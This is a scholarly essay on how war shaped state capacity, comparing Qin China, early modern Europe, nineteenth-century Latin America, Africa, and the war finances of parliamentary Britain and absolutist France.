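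Qin, on the western edge, was one of the weaker powers and lost a good deal of territory to Wei between 419 and 385 BC. In 356 BC its minister Shang Yang began reforms that borrowed heavily from earlier programmes, especially Wei's. Qin removed the nobility from government and set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to the individual household. It gave land to every registered man, which encouraged farming and let the government know whom to tax and conscript. Soldiers earned land, honours and servants for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion or surrender.

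Peasants owed a land tax, a head tax, military service and forced labour. One estimate puts the total at nearly two-thirds of what a household produced, but Hui warns that historians have not systematically studied the burden. Peasants received something in return. Hui's later chapter, *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, describes three bargains that competition forced on the rulers of the period: land in exchange for service, published laws meant to bind rulers as well as subjects, and freedom for thinkers, whom rival courts competed to hire.

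Qin started wars far more often after the reforms. It had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before 356 BC. It started 51 of the 95 that followed, and won 47 of those 51.

Qin's rivals might still have stopped it together, but they responded as allies to only eight of its 51 wars. The other six powers were busy taking land from one another, and fought 27 of the 95 wars among themselves. Qin encouraged these divisions with bribes and lies. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. The king accepted, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked Qin in fury, lost, and had to give up 600 *li* of his own. In 247 BC, after an allied army under a general from Wei had beaten Qin, Qin paid officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king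 of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

Qin conquered the last six states between 230 and 221 BC. The philosopher Mencius had said that a man with no inclination to kill would unify China. The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) contrasts this view with Legalism, the doctrine associated with Qin, which aimed only to increase the power of the state through strict rules, cruel punishments and conquest.

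The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, after fifteen years. Its government had kept demanding soldiers and labourers for frontier campaigns, walls and palaces. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, and a year later a group of conscripts rebelled because rain had delayed them and they believed the penalty for lateness was death. That story comes from Sima Qian, a historian who served the succeeding Han dynasty, so it may exaggerate Qin's harshness. But the revolt did spread quickly, and the old states reappeared for a time.

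Hui's three bargains suggest one reason for the collapse. Qin's rulers had made concessions because they needed willing soldiers and able advisers, who might otherwise serve a neighbour. After 221 BC, soldiers and advisers had no neighbouring state to move to. The Han kept much of Qin's administration but took much less from their subjects, cutting the land tax to a fifteenth of the harvest and later to a thirtieth.

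Hui explains Europe's different outcome partly by how its rulers paid for war. Qin had increased its own capacity to administer and tax, which Hui calls "self-strengthening reform". Early modern France and Spain relied instead on "self-weakening expedients": hiring mercenaries, selling public offices, borrowing more than they could repay and letting private contractors collect taxes. These methods produced large armies quickly but weakened rulers' control over money and troops. European trade had expanded before the state system formed, so rulers could turn to financiers and military contractors, who were not available to Chinese kings in the same way. European powers were also less ruthless toward one another, seldom carving up the loser of a war, and small states usually survived.

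The comparison shows that a balance of power doesn't always stop a conqueror. It can't establish how much each cause mattered, because it covers only two cases and they differ in almost every respect. Qin's victory is also weak evidence that extraction alone was enough to win, since a better coalition might have beaten the same army.

### One frontier or many

Between AD 0 and 1800, a single government ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years. Europe, by contrast, had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300. Qin's victory does not explain why China kept reuniting. Ko and colleagues attribute the contrast with Europe to the direction of outside threats. China's main threat came from mounted nomads to the north, while Europe faced weaker enemies on several sides, including Vikings, Magyars and Arabs.

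Their model treats a continent as a line of length 1. An army of strength M costs θM², so each added unit of strength costs more than the last. At a distance t from its capital, the army's strength falls to M − βt², where β measures how much distance weakens it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that enemies threaten both ends of the line and that holding each end takes a strength of 0.1β. An empire with its capital in the middle is half a unit from each end, so it loses 0.25β of its strength to distance and needs an army of 0.35β. Two states with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end lose only 0.0625β each, so each needs an army of 0.1625β. An army's cost is θ times the square of its size, which comes to about 0.12θβ² for the empire and 0.05θβ² for the two states together. When distance matters this much, two states can defend the line more cheaply than one empire.

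If only one end of the continent faces a severe threat, the state there must hold off the nomads and also compete with the state behind it, using only part of the continent's revenue. An empire could field the same army from the same place and pay for it with taxes from the whole continent. The frontier state is therefore likely to go bankrupt at a level of threat that an empire could survive.

The researchers tested the argument about China on records of nomad attacks from 220 BC to AD 1839. An attack made unity slightly less likely in the decade when it happened. Over the long run, each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher probability that China was united. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade, so the association is large. The century-by-century data for Europe are too coarse for the same test.

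These records begin a year after Qin's conquest, so they can help explain why China reunified but not why it first unified. The researchers also acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had eased. They explain that rise partly by the independent cities, which grew up while Europe was already divided and then obstructed large empires.

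The model also predicts lower taxes in an empire. A ruler without equal rivals needs a smaller army, and can keep subjects from revolting by taxing them less. Competing states have to arm against one another even when their subjects are unlikely to revolt. In 1750, tax revenue per head averaged 58 grams of silver in Europe, roughly 27 percent of the cost of bare subsistence, and about 12 grams in China, roughly 6 percent. Part of the rise in European central taxation replaced feudal dues, local taxes and church tithes, so people's total burden rose less than central revenue did.

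Light taxation left empires vulnerable to invasion, and when an empire's defences failed, there was no other state behind them to resist the invaders. China's population fell by about a third between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions.

### Form, size or rate of extraction

The same data help separate three things that competition might have favoured. They give tax revenue per head in grams of silver and total revenue in tons.

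| | Per head, 1700 | Per head, 1780 | Total, 1700 | Total, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 211 | 228 | 401 | 467 |
| England | 92 | 172 | 559 | 1,627 |
| France | 44 | 78 | 878 | 1,962 |
| China | 10 | 9 | 1,812 | 2,769 |

A large state could defeat a smaller one that taxed its people more heavily. In 1700 the Dutch paid nearly five times as much tax per head as the French, but they had little room to pay more, and by 1780 France raised over four times as much revenue in total. In 1795 French troops took Amsterdam. Revenue was only part of the cause, since the French monarchy had gone bankrupt in the meantime and the army of 1795 depended on mass conscription, which also favours a large population.

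Size alone did not ensure a state's survival. The Holy Roman Empire was large but could not make its members act together, and most of the powers that Qin destroyed were also large. The territorial form did not guarantee survival either. It helped small states gain recognition, but the German principalities that disappeared after 1803 had borders and rulers like those of other territorial states.

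Competition most plausibly favoured governments that could reliably direct the most resources against their rivals. A state's size limited the resources available, its rate of extraction determined how much of them the government collected, and its organisation determined whether provinces and towns would deliver. Spruyt is right about organisation, but his evidence does not show that sovereign territorial rule was the only way to get provinces and towns to deliver.

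The argument's second premise, that winning depends on extracted and reinvested resources, still holds in this form, but the winner need not be the state that taxes its citizens most heavily. A very large state can tax lightly and still outspend a small neighbour that taxes heavily. It loses that freedom when it faces a rival of its own size, as Qin's opponents did.

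## When war builds strong states and when it does not: Latin America and Africa

A dangerous rival does not always push a government to tax more. England and France fought the Hundred Years War from 1337 to 1453, and Italian cities fought one another throughout the Middle Ages, but governments that collected a large share of national income appeared in Europe only after 1500. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, attribute the delay to money. In their model, two rulers each decide how far to centralise taxation, knowing that they may fight each other and that the winner will take the loser's revenue.

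### How much money matters in war

At the start, local nobles collect the taxes and keep them. A ruler can take over their districts one at a time by buying off or defeating each noble. The ruler starts with those who resist least, so each extra unit of revenue costs more than the last. Raising revenue R costs a total of cR², where c is higher in a country with strong regional powers or religious divisions. If peace were certain, the ruler would stop at R = 1/c.

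If war comes, ruler H defeats ruler F with probability

p = L_H^α R_H^λ / (L_H^α R_H^λ + L_F^α R_F^λ)

L is the size of each army and R is each ruler's revenue. The exponent α measures how much army size affects the outcome, and λ measures how much revenue does. If the armies are the same size and H has twice F's revenue, H's chance of winning is one half when λ is 0, two thirds when λ is 1, and eight ninths when λ is 3.

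The threat of war gives a ruler one reason to raise more revenue and two reasons to raise less. More revenue improves the odds of seizing the rival's. But a conqueror may end up with whatever the ruler builds, and the war itself uses up money that the ruler would otherwise have enjoyed. When two identical countries face war with probability θ, each raises

R = (1/c) × [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4]

If λ is 1 and war is certain, revenue is half its peacetime level. The threat of war increases revenue only when λ is above 3. This formula is fully reliable only for λ up to 1, because above that the model may have no stable outcome. Gennaioli and Voth therefore study expensive wars with a simpler version, in which the odds of victory rise linearly with the gap in revenue.

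The table applies the simpler version to invented numbers. War is as likely as not, and revenue is 10 percent more costly to raise in the divided state than in the united one. (In this version λ is the slope of the line, so its values are not comparable with those above.)

| | United state's revenue | Divided state's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Peace is certain | 100 | 91 |
| War is possible, λ = 0.5 | 83 | 74 |
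| War is possible, λ = 0.8 | 104 | 89 |
| War is possible, λ = 0.9 | 114 | 96 |

When money matters little to the outcome of a war, the threat of war discourages both rulers from building state capacity. At the middle value of money's importance, the united state builds capacity, but the divided state raises less revenue than it would in peace, because a conqueror will probably take what it builds. At the highest value both build, but the gap between them is twice as wide as in peace. If the divided state also gets less fighting strength for its money, it stops competing altogether, and its revenue falls as money becomes more important, while its rival's rises.

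In the model, who attacks whom also depends on how much money matters in war. When it matters little, poor rulers attack rich ones because they have a fair chance of winning and much to gain, and war breaks up large concentrations of revenue. Those concentrations grow when money matters a great deal, because rich rulers then attack poor ones. Frequent war could therefore have kept medieval Europe fragmented and later helped to consolidate it.

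### England, Poland and 374 battles

The military revolution also brought permanent navies and soldiers who trained all year, and war regularly took 80 percent or more of government spending. To find out whether money won battles, Gennaioli and Voth compared both sides' revenues in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer power won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, the richer power won more often than its opponent, and was up to three times as likely to win when its advantage was large.

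The statistical evidence for this change is weaker than the total of 374 battles suggests. The main regressions use 257 of them, and the one for the years before 1650 uses only 38. The estimated effect of money is larger after 1650 but significant only at the 10 percent level, and with so few early battles, the true effect could easily have been the same in both periods.

Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as revenue per head in days of urban wages. Between 1500 and 1780 it rose from 1.5 days to 15.5 in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. They class a state as divided if it was large, had a mixed population and contained many territories that had been independent in 1300. In divided states, tax pressure fell from one half-century to the next in about 13 percent of cases before 1650 and in 33 percent afterwards. In undivided states, it never fell before 1650 and fell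 in 13 percent of cases afterwards. These figures come from only 17 states, and Gennaioli and Voth present them as correlations that fit their model, not as proof of cause.

Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5 percent of it in 1780. Its kings needed the consent of the Sejm, an assembly of nobles in which any member could veto a reform. By 1780 Prussia had an army of 181,000, Austria one of 253,000 and Russia one of 408,000. The Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded the following year, and the final partition came in 1795. In the model, the ruler of a divided state decides that competing is not worthwhile. Polish kings had less choice, because the nobles could stop them and Russia, which preferred a weak neighbour, had helped to preserve the veto.

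Qin is harder to fit into the model. Gennaioli and Voth include early China among the places where frequent war did not produce highly centralised states, yet Qin became one many centuries before gunpowder, largely to obtain soldiers, labour and grain. The model holds army size fixed, so it cannot represent a state that grows strong by conscripting more of its people. War can reward extraction even when money is scarce, provided that governments can extract the resources that win wars.

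### Latin America, where the losers survived

The best-known case that war did not build states outside Europe is the sociologist Miguel Centeno's *Blood and Debt* (1997), a study of war and taxation in nineteenth-century Latin America. Using data from 11 countries, Centeno found that a government's response to war depended on whether it could get resources from outside, how well organised it already was, and whether it had allies in society. War would not build institutions where no political authority already existed.

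Centeno's 2002 book, *Blood and Debt*, describes Latin America's international wars as few and limited. Governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties, so they did not need officials who could assess a landowner's income. They also had little fear of conquest. Stuenkel's 2016 review of the book notes that the region's borders are much the same as in the mid-nineteenth century, and that no Latin American state lost its independence as Poland and Saxony did. Centeno's later summary, *The Peaceful Century*, describes how weak institutions and the rarity of war sustained each other.

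Schenoni (2021), in *Bringing War Back in*, replies that this account fits the twentieth century better than the nineteenth. Between 1820 and 1914, Latin American states fought 8 international wars and European states 11. The Latin American wars were longer (25 months on average, compared with 6 in Europe) and killed a larger share of the population (1.23 percent, compared with 0.29). Latin America also had fewer pairs of neighbouring states that could fight, 47 to Europe's 259 in 1850, so its wars were about four times as frequent per pair. The Paraguayan War of 1864–1870, in which Paraguay fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, caused some 310,000 battle deaths, more than the Crimean War.

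But the nineteenth century was unusually peaceful for Europe. Great powers were at war in 95 percent of the years in the sixteenth century and only 40 percent in the nineteenth. Latin America may have been as warlike as Europe in 1850 and still far less warlike than Europe in 1650, the period that bellicist theory was meant to explain.

More importantly, Schenoni examines what happens to states after a war. In Europe, many of the losers disappeared, so historians cannot compare their later tax revenue with that of the winners. The survivors were strong states with long records of war, but studying them alone cannot show whether war strengthened them or only removed the weak ones. In late nineteenth-century Latin America, every loser survived, so elimination cannot explain any difference between winners and losers. Comparing them therefore tests whether war builds capacity inside a state,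 separately from whether it eliminates weak states.

Schenoni expects victory to strengthen states and defeat to weaken them. Preparing for war strengthens politicians and officials in the capital, who want a larger army and more taxes, against landowners and local strongmen, who want to be left alone. Victory makes their wartime coalition popular and its policies hard to reverse. Defeat discredits both, and the landowners and strongmen who opposed the war take over and dismantle what the government has built.

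To test this, Schenoni followed 18 countries from 1865 to 1913 and compared the losers of wars with the other countries, before and after each defeat. In the simplest model, defeat left a country with 1,719 fewer miles of railway and about 41 percent less government revenue per head. (The article gives the revenue loss as 70 percent, but its coefficient of −0.533 on a logarithmic scale works out at 41.) Controls for exports, army size, urbanisation and other differences reduce the losses to 391 miles and about 17 percent. For comparison, the average country had 2,025 miles of railway in 1900. A third model, which controls for the previous year's mileage or revenue, gives losses of only 12 miles and 2 percent, but these are one-year effects, and the revenue loss would accumulate to about 16 percent.

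The railway result has not held up. Gachet and Baquero-Mendez (2026), in *Victory, Institutions, and State Formation in Latin America*, re-ran the model with controls and found that Schenoni had not properly accounted for how similar observations from the same country are. When they corrected this, the effect on railways was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on revenue was borderline. In a smaller set of 14 countries, the loss of revenue was larger, about 26 percent, and clearer. It was largest where the colonial economy had depended on plantations or mines with imported labour. They also doubt that railways measure state capacity at all, since many lines ran from inland producers to a port and served local elites.

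Paraguay is Schenoni's most dramatic case. Before the war, its government owned 90 percent of the land, controlled 80 percent of trade, ran an iron foundry and a shipyard, and had an army of about 40,000, larger than those of its three enemies combined. The army peaked at 70,000 during the war and had 2,500 soldiers afterwards. Their pay took up a fifth of the budget, and the government sold off the public land in the 1880s. Schenoni (2025), in *Beyond Colonialism*, uses a weighted average of similar countries to estimate that, two decades after the war, an undefeated Paraguay would have collected three times as much revenue as the country actually did. But the war also killed or displaced so much of the population that a government run by almost any faction would have been weak afterwards.

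The War of the Pacific (1879–1883), in which Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia, shows the politics more clearly. Peru had been building a stronger state in the 1870s. It took its first national census, made schooling compulsory and, when war came, taxed income, property and sugar exports. After the early defeats, the rebel leader Nicolás de Piérola seized power and reversed much of this, and a postwar government left each department to collect its own taxes. In Chile, the army gained influence, and the state railway company laid 2,000 miles of track in six years. In the civil war of 1891, Chileans fought over whether the president or congress should control the state, and neither side wanted a smaller one.

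Revenue is an imperfect measure of state strength, even when comparing Chile and Peru after 1883. Chile had captured valuable nitrate fields, and a government can tax nitrate exports at the port without knowing much about its citizens. Some of the difference in revenue between the two countries therefore came from what they had to export.

### Who pays for the war

Centeno and Schenoni also disagree about foreign money. Schenoni found that about half of the states fighting in nineteenth-century Latin America were in default on their debts or under naval blockade, so they could not easily borrow or collect customs. Military disputes did not increase borrowing or customs revenue. Instead, currencies lost about 20 percent of their value, which passed the cost of war on to the population. Coups and civil wars also became two to three times more likely during wars.

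The political scientist Didac Queralt offers a way to reconcile the two accounts in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* (2019), a study of wars around the world since 1816. Queralt argues that the effect of a war depends on how the government pays for it. Raising taxes leaves a stronger administration behind, as in Tilly's account. A foreign loan can have the same effect if the government raises taxes to repay it. But many nineteenth-century borrowers defaulted, and their creditors then wrote off part of the debt or accepted assets instead. Piérola, for instance, sold Peru's national railways to foreign holders of its debt. Governments that settled their debts this way had fought wars without building the tax systems to pay for them. Britain also borrowed heavily for its wars, but it borrowed mostly at home and used taxes to cover the interest.

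If Queralt is right, cheap foreign credit weakened the link between war and state-building just as Latin American governments were fighting their largest wars. Centeno's account would then fit governments that could still borrow, and Schenoni's would fit those that lenders had cut off.

### Africa's secure borders and costly wars

The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argues that many African states are weak partly because African rulers did not face the kind of wars that European rulers did. Before colonial rule, geography gave them less reason to fight over territory. *Is Africa Different?* (Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato 2019) cites Herbst's figures for population density in 1500, which were about 2 people per square kilometre in sub-Saharan Africa, 14 in Europe and 46 in Japan. Land was plentiful and labour was scarce, so armies mostly raided for captives. A European prince had to administer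 a conquered province to tax it, but raiders could take their captives home or sell them.

After independence, African governments protected one another's borders. Herbst (1990), in *War and the State in Africa*, explains that leaders in the early 1960s feared a chain of secessions and agreed through the Organization of African Unity to keep the borders they had inherited from colonial rule. The agreement worked, and even when Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979 and overthrew the dictator Idi Amin, it annexed no territory. Very weak states could therefore survive, including some that stronger neighbours would probably have absorbed in early modern Europe.

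Without a foreign threat, African governments had trouble persuading people to pay more tax, and many relied on customs duties, which they could collect at a few border posts. In the 1980s tariffs supplied 20.5 percent of the average African government's revenue, compared with 12.9 percent in developing countries generally and 1.3 percent in industrialised ones. High tariffs encouraged smuggling and corruption, and overvalued currencies hurt exporters.

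Herbst does not think Africa's many civil wars can strengthen states the way wars between states can. An invasion threatens everybody in a country and can unite them behind a tax, whereas a civil war sets taxpayers against each other and may leave part of the territory outside the government's control. Herbst cites South Korea and Taiwan as modern states that grew strong under constant threat. Both also received a great deal of American aid, so outside help does not always remove a government's reason to strengthen the state.

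Herbst treats sub-Saharan Africa as a region with too little war between states. Dincecco and colleagues ask whether war had the same effects there as elsewhere. They matched 1,654 conflicts from between 1400 and 1799 to the modern countries where they were fought: 807 in Europe, 520 in Asia, 229 in sub-Saharan Africa and 98 in North Africa. They compared how often wars were fought in each country in those centuries with its taxes and civil wars in recent decades. They measure fiscal capacity by the share of taxes that comes from income tax, since income is much harder to tax than goods passing through a port.

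In Europe, Asia and North Africa, countries with more past warfare now collect a larger share of their taxes from income, and are no more prone to civil war than those with less. Dincecco and colleagues call these "common-interest states", the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson's term for states that can tax effectively and are peaceful at home. In sub-Saharan Africa, countries with more past warfare have had much more civil war since 1950. Dincecco and colleagues classify them as "special-interest states", which can also tax effectively but suffer frequent civil conflict. One social group may capture such a government and use its revenue for its own benefit, which gives other groups a reason to fight for control.

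The slave trade may explain part of the contrast. Dincecco and colleagues cite research by Warren Whatley and Rob Gillezeau, who argue that Atlantic demand made Africans more valuable to their neighbours as slaves than as taxpayers. Those who waged war then gained more from raiding than from administration, and their wars left small, divided communities with good reason to distrust each other.

The African half of this finding is uncertain. The estimated link between past war and income tax is similar in sub-Saharan Africa and elsewhere, but the African estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, so the evidence that these states can tax well is weak. The link between past war and civil war is stronger, but it loses statistical significance in the main test if Angola is left out. Historians have also probably missed many African raids, which left fewer records than European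 campaigns. The comparison spans at least 150 years, including the whole colonial period, although the results hold after controlling for which European power ruled each country.

### When war builds capacity

War gives rulers a reason to build strong states when victory depends on resources they can extract from their own societies and they have no easier source. Those resources were tax money in eighteenth-century Europe, and conscripts and grain in ancient China. Rulers who can pay for a war with foreign loans, customs duties, captured nitrate fields or the sale of slaves don't need much government to do so.

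A ruler with every reason to build a strong state may still be unable to. Reform takes wealth and power from nobles, landowners or regional leaders, so the central government has to be able to overrule them or offer them something in return. Poland's government did not gain that ability in time to prevent partition, and Centeno thinks that most Latin American governments fought their wars before they had it.

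The state must also emerge from the war able to keep what it has built. A threat grave enough to make people accept new taxes may also destroy the tax base. Herbst points out that the Hundred Years War lasted so long that it exhausted both sides, and their governments improvised instead of reforming. Paraguay had one of the most capable governments in its region and lost nearly all of it in six years of war.

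These conditions limit two premises of the argument that power-seeking states prevail. The second premise, that winning depends on the resources a state extracts and reinvests, was truer in some periods than in others, because military technology and access to outside money both change. The fourth premise, that such states prevail by elimination or emulation, can fail in two ways. Weak states can last for generations where neighbours agree not to conquer them. A government that falls far behind a rival may also stop trying to catch up, in which case the rival's strength weakens it without eliminating it or leading it to emulate the rival.

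## Consent as a source of military power: parliamentary Britain and absolutist France

Between 1688 and 1788, Britain won three of four wars against France, according to *Macroeconomic Features of the French Revolution*, even though France was larger. In the 1780s France had about three times Britain's population and produced more than twice as much. The French king also looked stronger at home because he ruled without a national assembly, while a British king after 1688 needed Parliament's agreement for any new tax.

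John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) made "fiscal-military state" the standard term for the kind of government Britain built in these years. The British state spent between half and three quarters of its revenue on war, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books. War at sea was especially expensive. In 1780 a 74-gun warship cost £50,000 to build, ten times as much as England's largest factory, according to *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, 2025).

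### Taxes and debts in the two countries

The tax figures below are for England alone and come from *Paying for War and Building States* (Saylor and Wheeler 2017). Most of the other figures come from *Tontines, Public Finance, and Revolution in France and England, 1688–1789* (Weir 1989), converted at 24 livres to the pound. The shares of national income are approximate and combine the two sources.

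| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 1780s | about 9 million | about 27 million |
| National product per head, 1780s | 345 livres | 262 livres |
| Tax per head, 1688 | 3.07 g of gold | 2.94 g of gold |
| Tax per head, 1788 | 12.87 g of gold | 5.47 g of gold |
| Tax as a share of national income, 1780s | about 12% | about 7% |
| Government debt, 1780s | £217 million | £162–191 million |
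| Debt as a share of a year's national income, 1780s | about 160% | about 55–65% |
| Yearly payments on the debt, 1780s | £9.2 million | £12.2 million |

In 1688 England and France taxed their subjects about equally. A century later, the English paid more than twice as much per head as the French, and the British government owed far more relative to national income. France had the smaller debt but paid more each year to service it. Weir estimates that at least 30 percent of the French payment went to principal, which leaves no more than about £8.5 million in interest. Yet France, not Britain, ran into a financial crisis in 1788.

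French totals from earlier in the century are much less reliable. Saylor and Wheeler give the debt of 1715 as 600 million livres and also as a year's national product. If both were right, the crown's revenue of 166 million livres would have been more than a quarter of national income, which is not believable for a government that taxed as little as France's. Tilly's figure for the same debt is five times theirs.

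### What a doubtful promise costs

A king who borrows has a reason to repay, because he will want to borrow again. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that this reason is weakest in wartime. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about his credit in ten years, so he is most tempted to default when he is borrowing most. Lenders know this and charge him higher interest. If a merchant can earn 4 percent from a safe borrower and sees a one in fifty chance each year that the king will repay nothing, he must charge the king a little over 6 percent to expect the same return.

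A difference of two percentage points in the interest rate can determine how long a country can fight. Suppose that a war costs £5 million a year more than the government's ordinary revenue, and that the government can raise £1 million a year in new taxes to pay interest. At 4 percent, £1 million covers the interest on loans of £25 million, enough for five years of war. At 6 percent, it covers the interest on only £16.7 million, enough for three years and four months. To fight for five years at 6 percent, the government would have to raise £1.5 million a year in new taxes. It would also keep paying the extra £500,000 every year after the war, enough at 1780 prices to build ten 74-gun ships.

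The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, gave lenders reason to be wary. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and forced his creditors to renew the loan each year without paying them anything more. The crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the loan in 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672.

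After Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, a king could no longer break such promises on his own. Only Parliament could approve new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit spending. The crown could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against it. For each new long-term loan, Parliament assigned a tax by law to pay the interest. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, which could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments.

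Parliament could in principle have defaulted as readily as a king. North and Weingast think it refrained because it represented people with wealth to lose and because a default now needed the cooperation of several bodies. The king also gained, because Parliament voted William enough taxes to fight a major war against France, which the Stuarts could not have afforded.

Government spending rose from £1.8 million in 1688 to £7.9 million in 1697, and debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. In the 1680s the crown had borrowed small sums for short periods at 6 to 30 percent, when the Dutch could borrow long-term at 4 percent. The new government paid 14 percent on its first large long-term loan, in 1693, but borrowed at 6 to 8 percent by the end of the decade and at 3 percent in the 1730s.

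### Did Parliament make the loans cheap?

Interest rates took almost forty years to fall after the Revolution of 1688, which makes the new constitution a less likely cause. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for those four decades, partly because of war, and that they rose and fell with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Rates had been falling before the Revolution, too. Sussman's *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* uses the records of London's city government and finds a drop of 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, most of which matched a fall in Amsterdam.

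These findings seriously weaken the claim that the settlement of 1688 made credit cheap, but they do less to weaken the claim that it made credit available. In the 1690s, lenders lent the government about sixteen times the old debt in nine years. It is not surprising that they asked for high interest, since they were lending during a war and James II might well have repudiated the debt if he had returned.

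The political scientist David Stasavage, whose work Saylor and Wheeler build on, attributes the later fall in borrowing costs to party politics. The Whigs, the party of London's merchants and financiers, dominated government from 1715. Their rivals, the Tories, represented landowners who disliked war taxes, and some Tories spoke openly of defaulting. On this account, a parliament reassures lenders only when it is controlled by people who want the debt repaid. But English taxes had already risen a good deal by 1700, so Whig dominance cannot have started the growth of revenue.

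Other historians put more weight on the tax offices. Patrick O'Brien thinks Parliament had little influence over the strategic and foreign policies that determined what the government spent. Brewer emphasises the excise, a tax on goods such as beer and candles, and the officers who travelled the country to assess it. He considered the Excise Office closer to Weber's idea of a bureaucracy than any other government agency in eighteenth-century Europe. England had stopped tax farming, the sale to private contractors of the right to collect taxes, in 1671 for customs and 1683 for the excise, both before the Revolution. But local notables still administered the land tax, the largest source of revenue until about 1713, and they tended to assess their neighbours' land too low. Under the Whigs, excise and stamp duties replaced the land tax as the main source and typically supplied about half of revenue.

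Dal Bó and colleagues have revised part of Brewer's account by separating indirect tax revenue by commodity. They found that traded goods supplied around 40 percent of it early in the eighteenth century and more than half around 1800. Officers collected the excise on imports as well as domestic goods, often in the port of London, although historians had treated it as a tax on goods made and consumed in Britain. Much of the revenue from traded goods came from tea, tobacco, sugar and other goods whose trade depended on British naval and colonial power, so Britain's wars helped to create some of the revenue that paid for them.

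A rough calculation suggests that taxation contributed more to Britain's advantage than cheap credit did. If Britain had paid two percentage points more on its debt in the 1780s, the extra interest would have been about £4.3 million a year. If it had taxed the same share of national income as France did, it would have collected about £7 million a year less. The two are hard to separate completely, since lenders charged Britain less partly because they could see the taxes that would repay them.

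### An absolute king who could not tax the rich

Absolutist governments could also increase their revenue substantially. Üzümçeker (2023), in *Warfare, State Capacity and the Ruler's Credible Threat*, objects that North and Weingast's argument does not explain how France and Russia did so without a parliament to make their promises credible. French taxes per head nearly doubled between 1688 and 1788, while in England they rose fourfold. The French increase was smaller largely because the king was less powerful than the word "absolute" implies.

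The French crown could break its promises to creditors. It changed the official value of the livre 41 times between 1695 and 1715, and repeatedly cancelled or reduced its debts. But earlier kings had raised money by selling offices, privileges and tax exemptions. As Sargent (1991) explains in *The Macroeconomic Causes and Consequences of The French Revolution*, these sales left their successors with salaries to pay and fewer people to tax. In 1710, with the crown close to bankruptcy, Louis XIV's finance minister introduced an income tax that applied to nobles. They reported their own wealth, perhaps understating it by 80 percent, and still forced the crown to repeal the tax in 1717. In the 1760s the government proposed a national land survey so that it could tax landowners properly, but the *parlements*, law courts run by nobles with a say over new taxes, blocked it.

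Saylor and Wheeler suggest why nobles tolerated a government that kept defaulting on them. In a large sample of Parisian loans from 1730 to 1788, nobles did 62 percent of the lending and 85 percent of the borrowing, while merchants did 23 percent and 8 percent. When the crown devalued the currency, nobles lost as lenders but gained more as borrowers. Merchants mostly lost, but they had little political influence. This explanation may well be true, but the nobles' exemption from most taxes was already reason enough for them to oppose a land tax.

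Velde and Weir, in *The Financial Market and Government Debt Policy in France, 1746–1793*, trace the crown's persistent risk of default to these obstacles to taxation. Because the king was free to default, lenders charged high rates even on the safest French debt. On average, France paid 1.7 percentage points more than Britain in the 1750s and 3.5 points more in the 1770s, after another default in 1770.

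Collecting taxes without consent may also have provoked unrest. Economists Tommaso Giommoni, Gabriel Loumeau and Marco Tabellini compared about 435 French districts. NBER's *Taxation and the Origins of the French Revolution*, a digest of their work, reports roughly twice as many riots between 1750 and 1789 in the most heavily taxed quarter of districts as in the most lightly taxed quarter. Heavily taxed districts may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that taxes caused the riots.

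French royal finances came close to collapse again in 1788. Earlier crises had ended in default, but this time Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, to redistribute the tax burden. Reformers wanted to copy Britain's limits on the king, hoping that France could then manage its debt as Britain did and gain similar military power.

### Ten states and their budgets

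Britain and France differed in so many ways that comparing the two cannot show how much the limits on their kings mattered. In *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, Cox and Dincecco run a broader test, following ten European states for more than 250 years, up to the First World War, and recording when each adopted a "credible budget". They define this as a budget that has the force of law, expires after a fixed term, usually a year, and is open to audit by parliament. A king with such a budget has to come back for more money and show how he spent the last grant.

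States with credible budgets spent 36 to 44 percent more per head in wartime than in peacetime. War added hardly any spending in states without them, according to Ratner's *Monetary Policy by Other Means*, a summary of the same research. Rulers of those states instead demanded labour and soldiers directly from their subjects.

Leaving out draws, coalitions with credible budgets won 79 percent of their wars against opponents without them, and 73 percent of those fought in Europe. In the statistical model, gaining a budgetary advantage would raise a coalition's chance of victory from 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. The results do not depend on any single country and hold after allowing for economic development and the strength of opponents.

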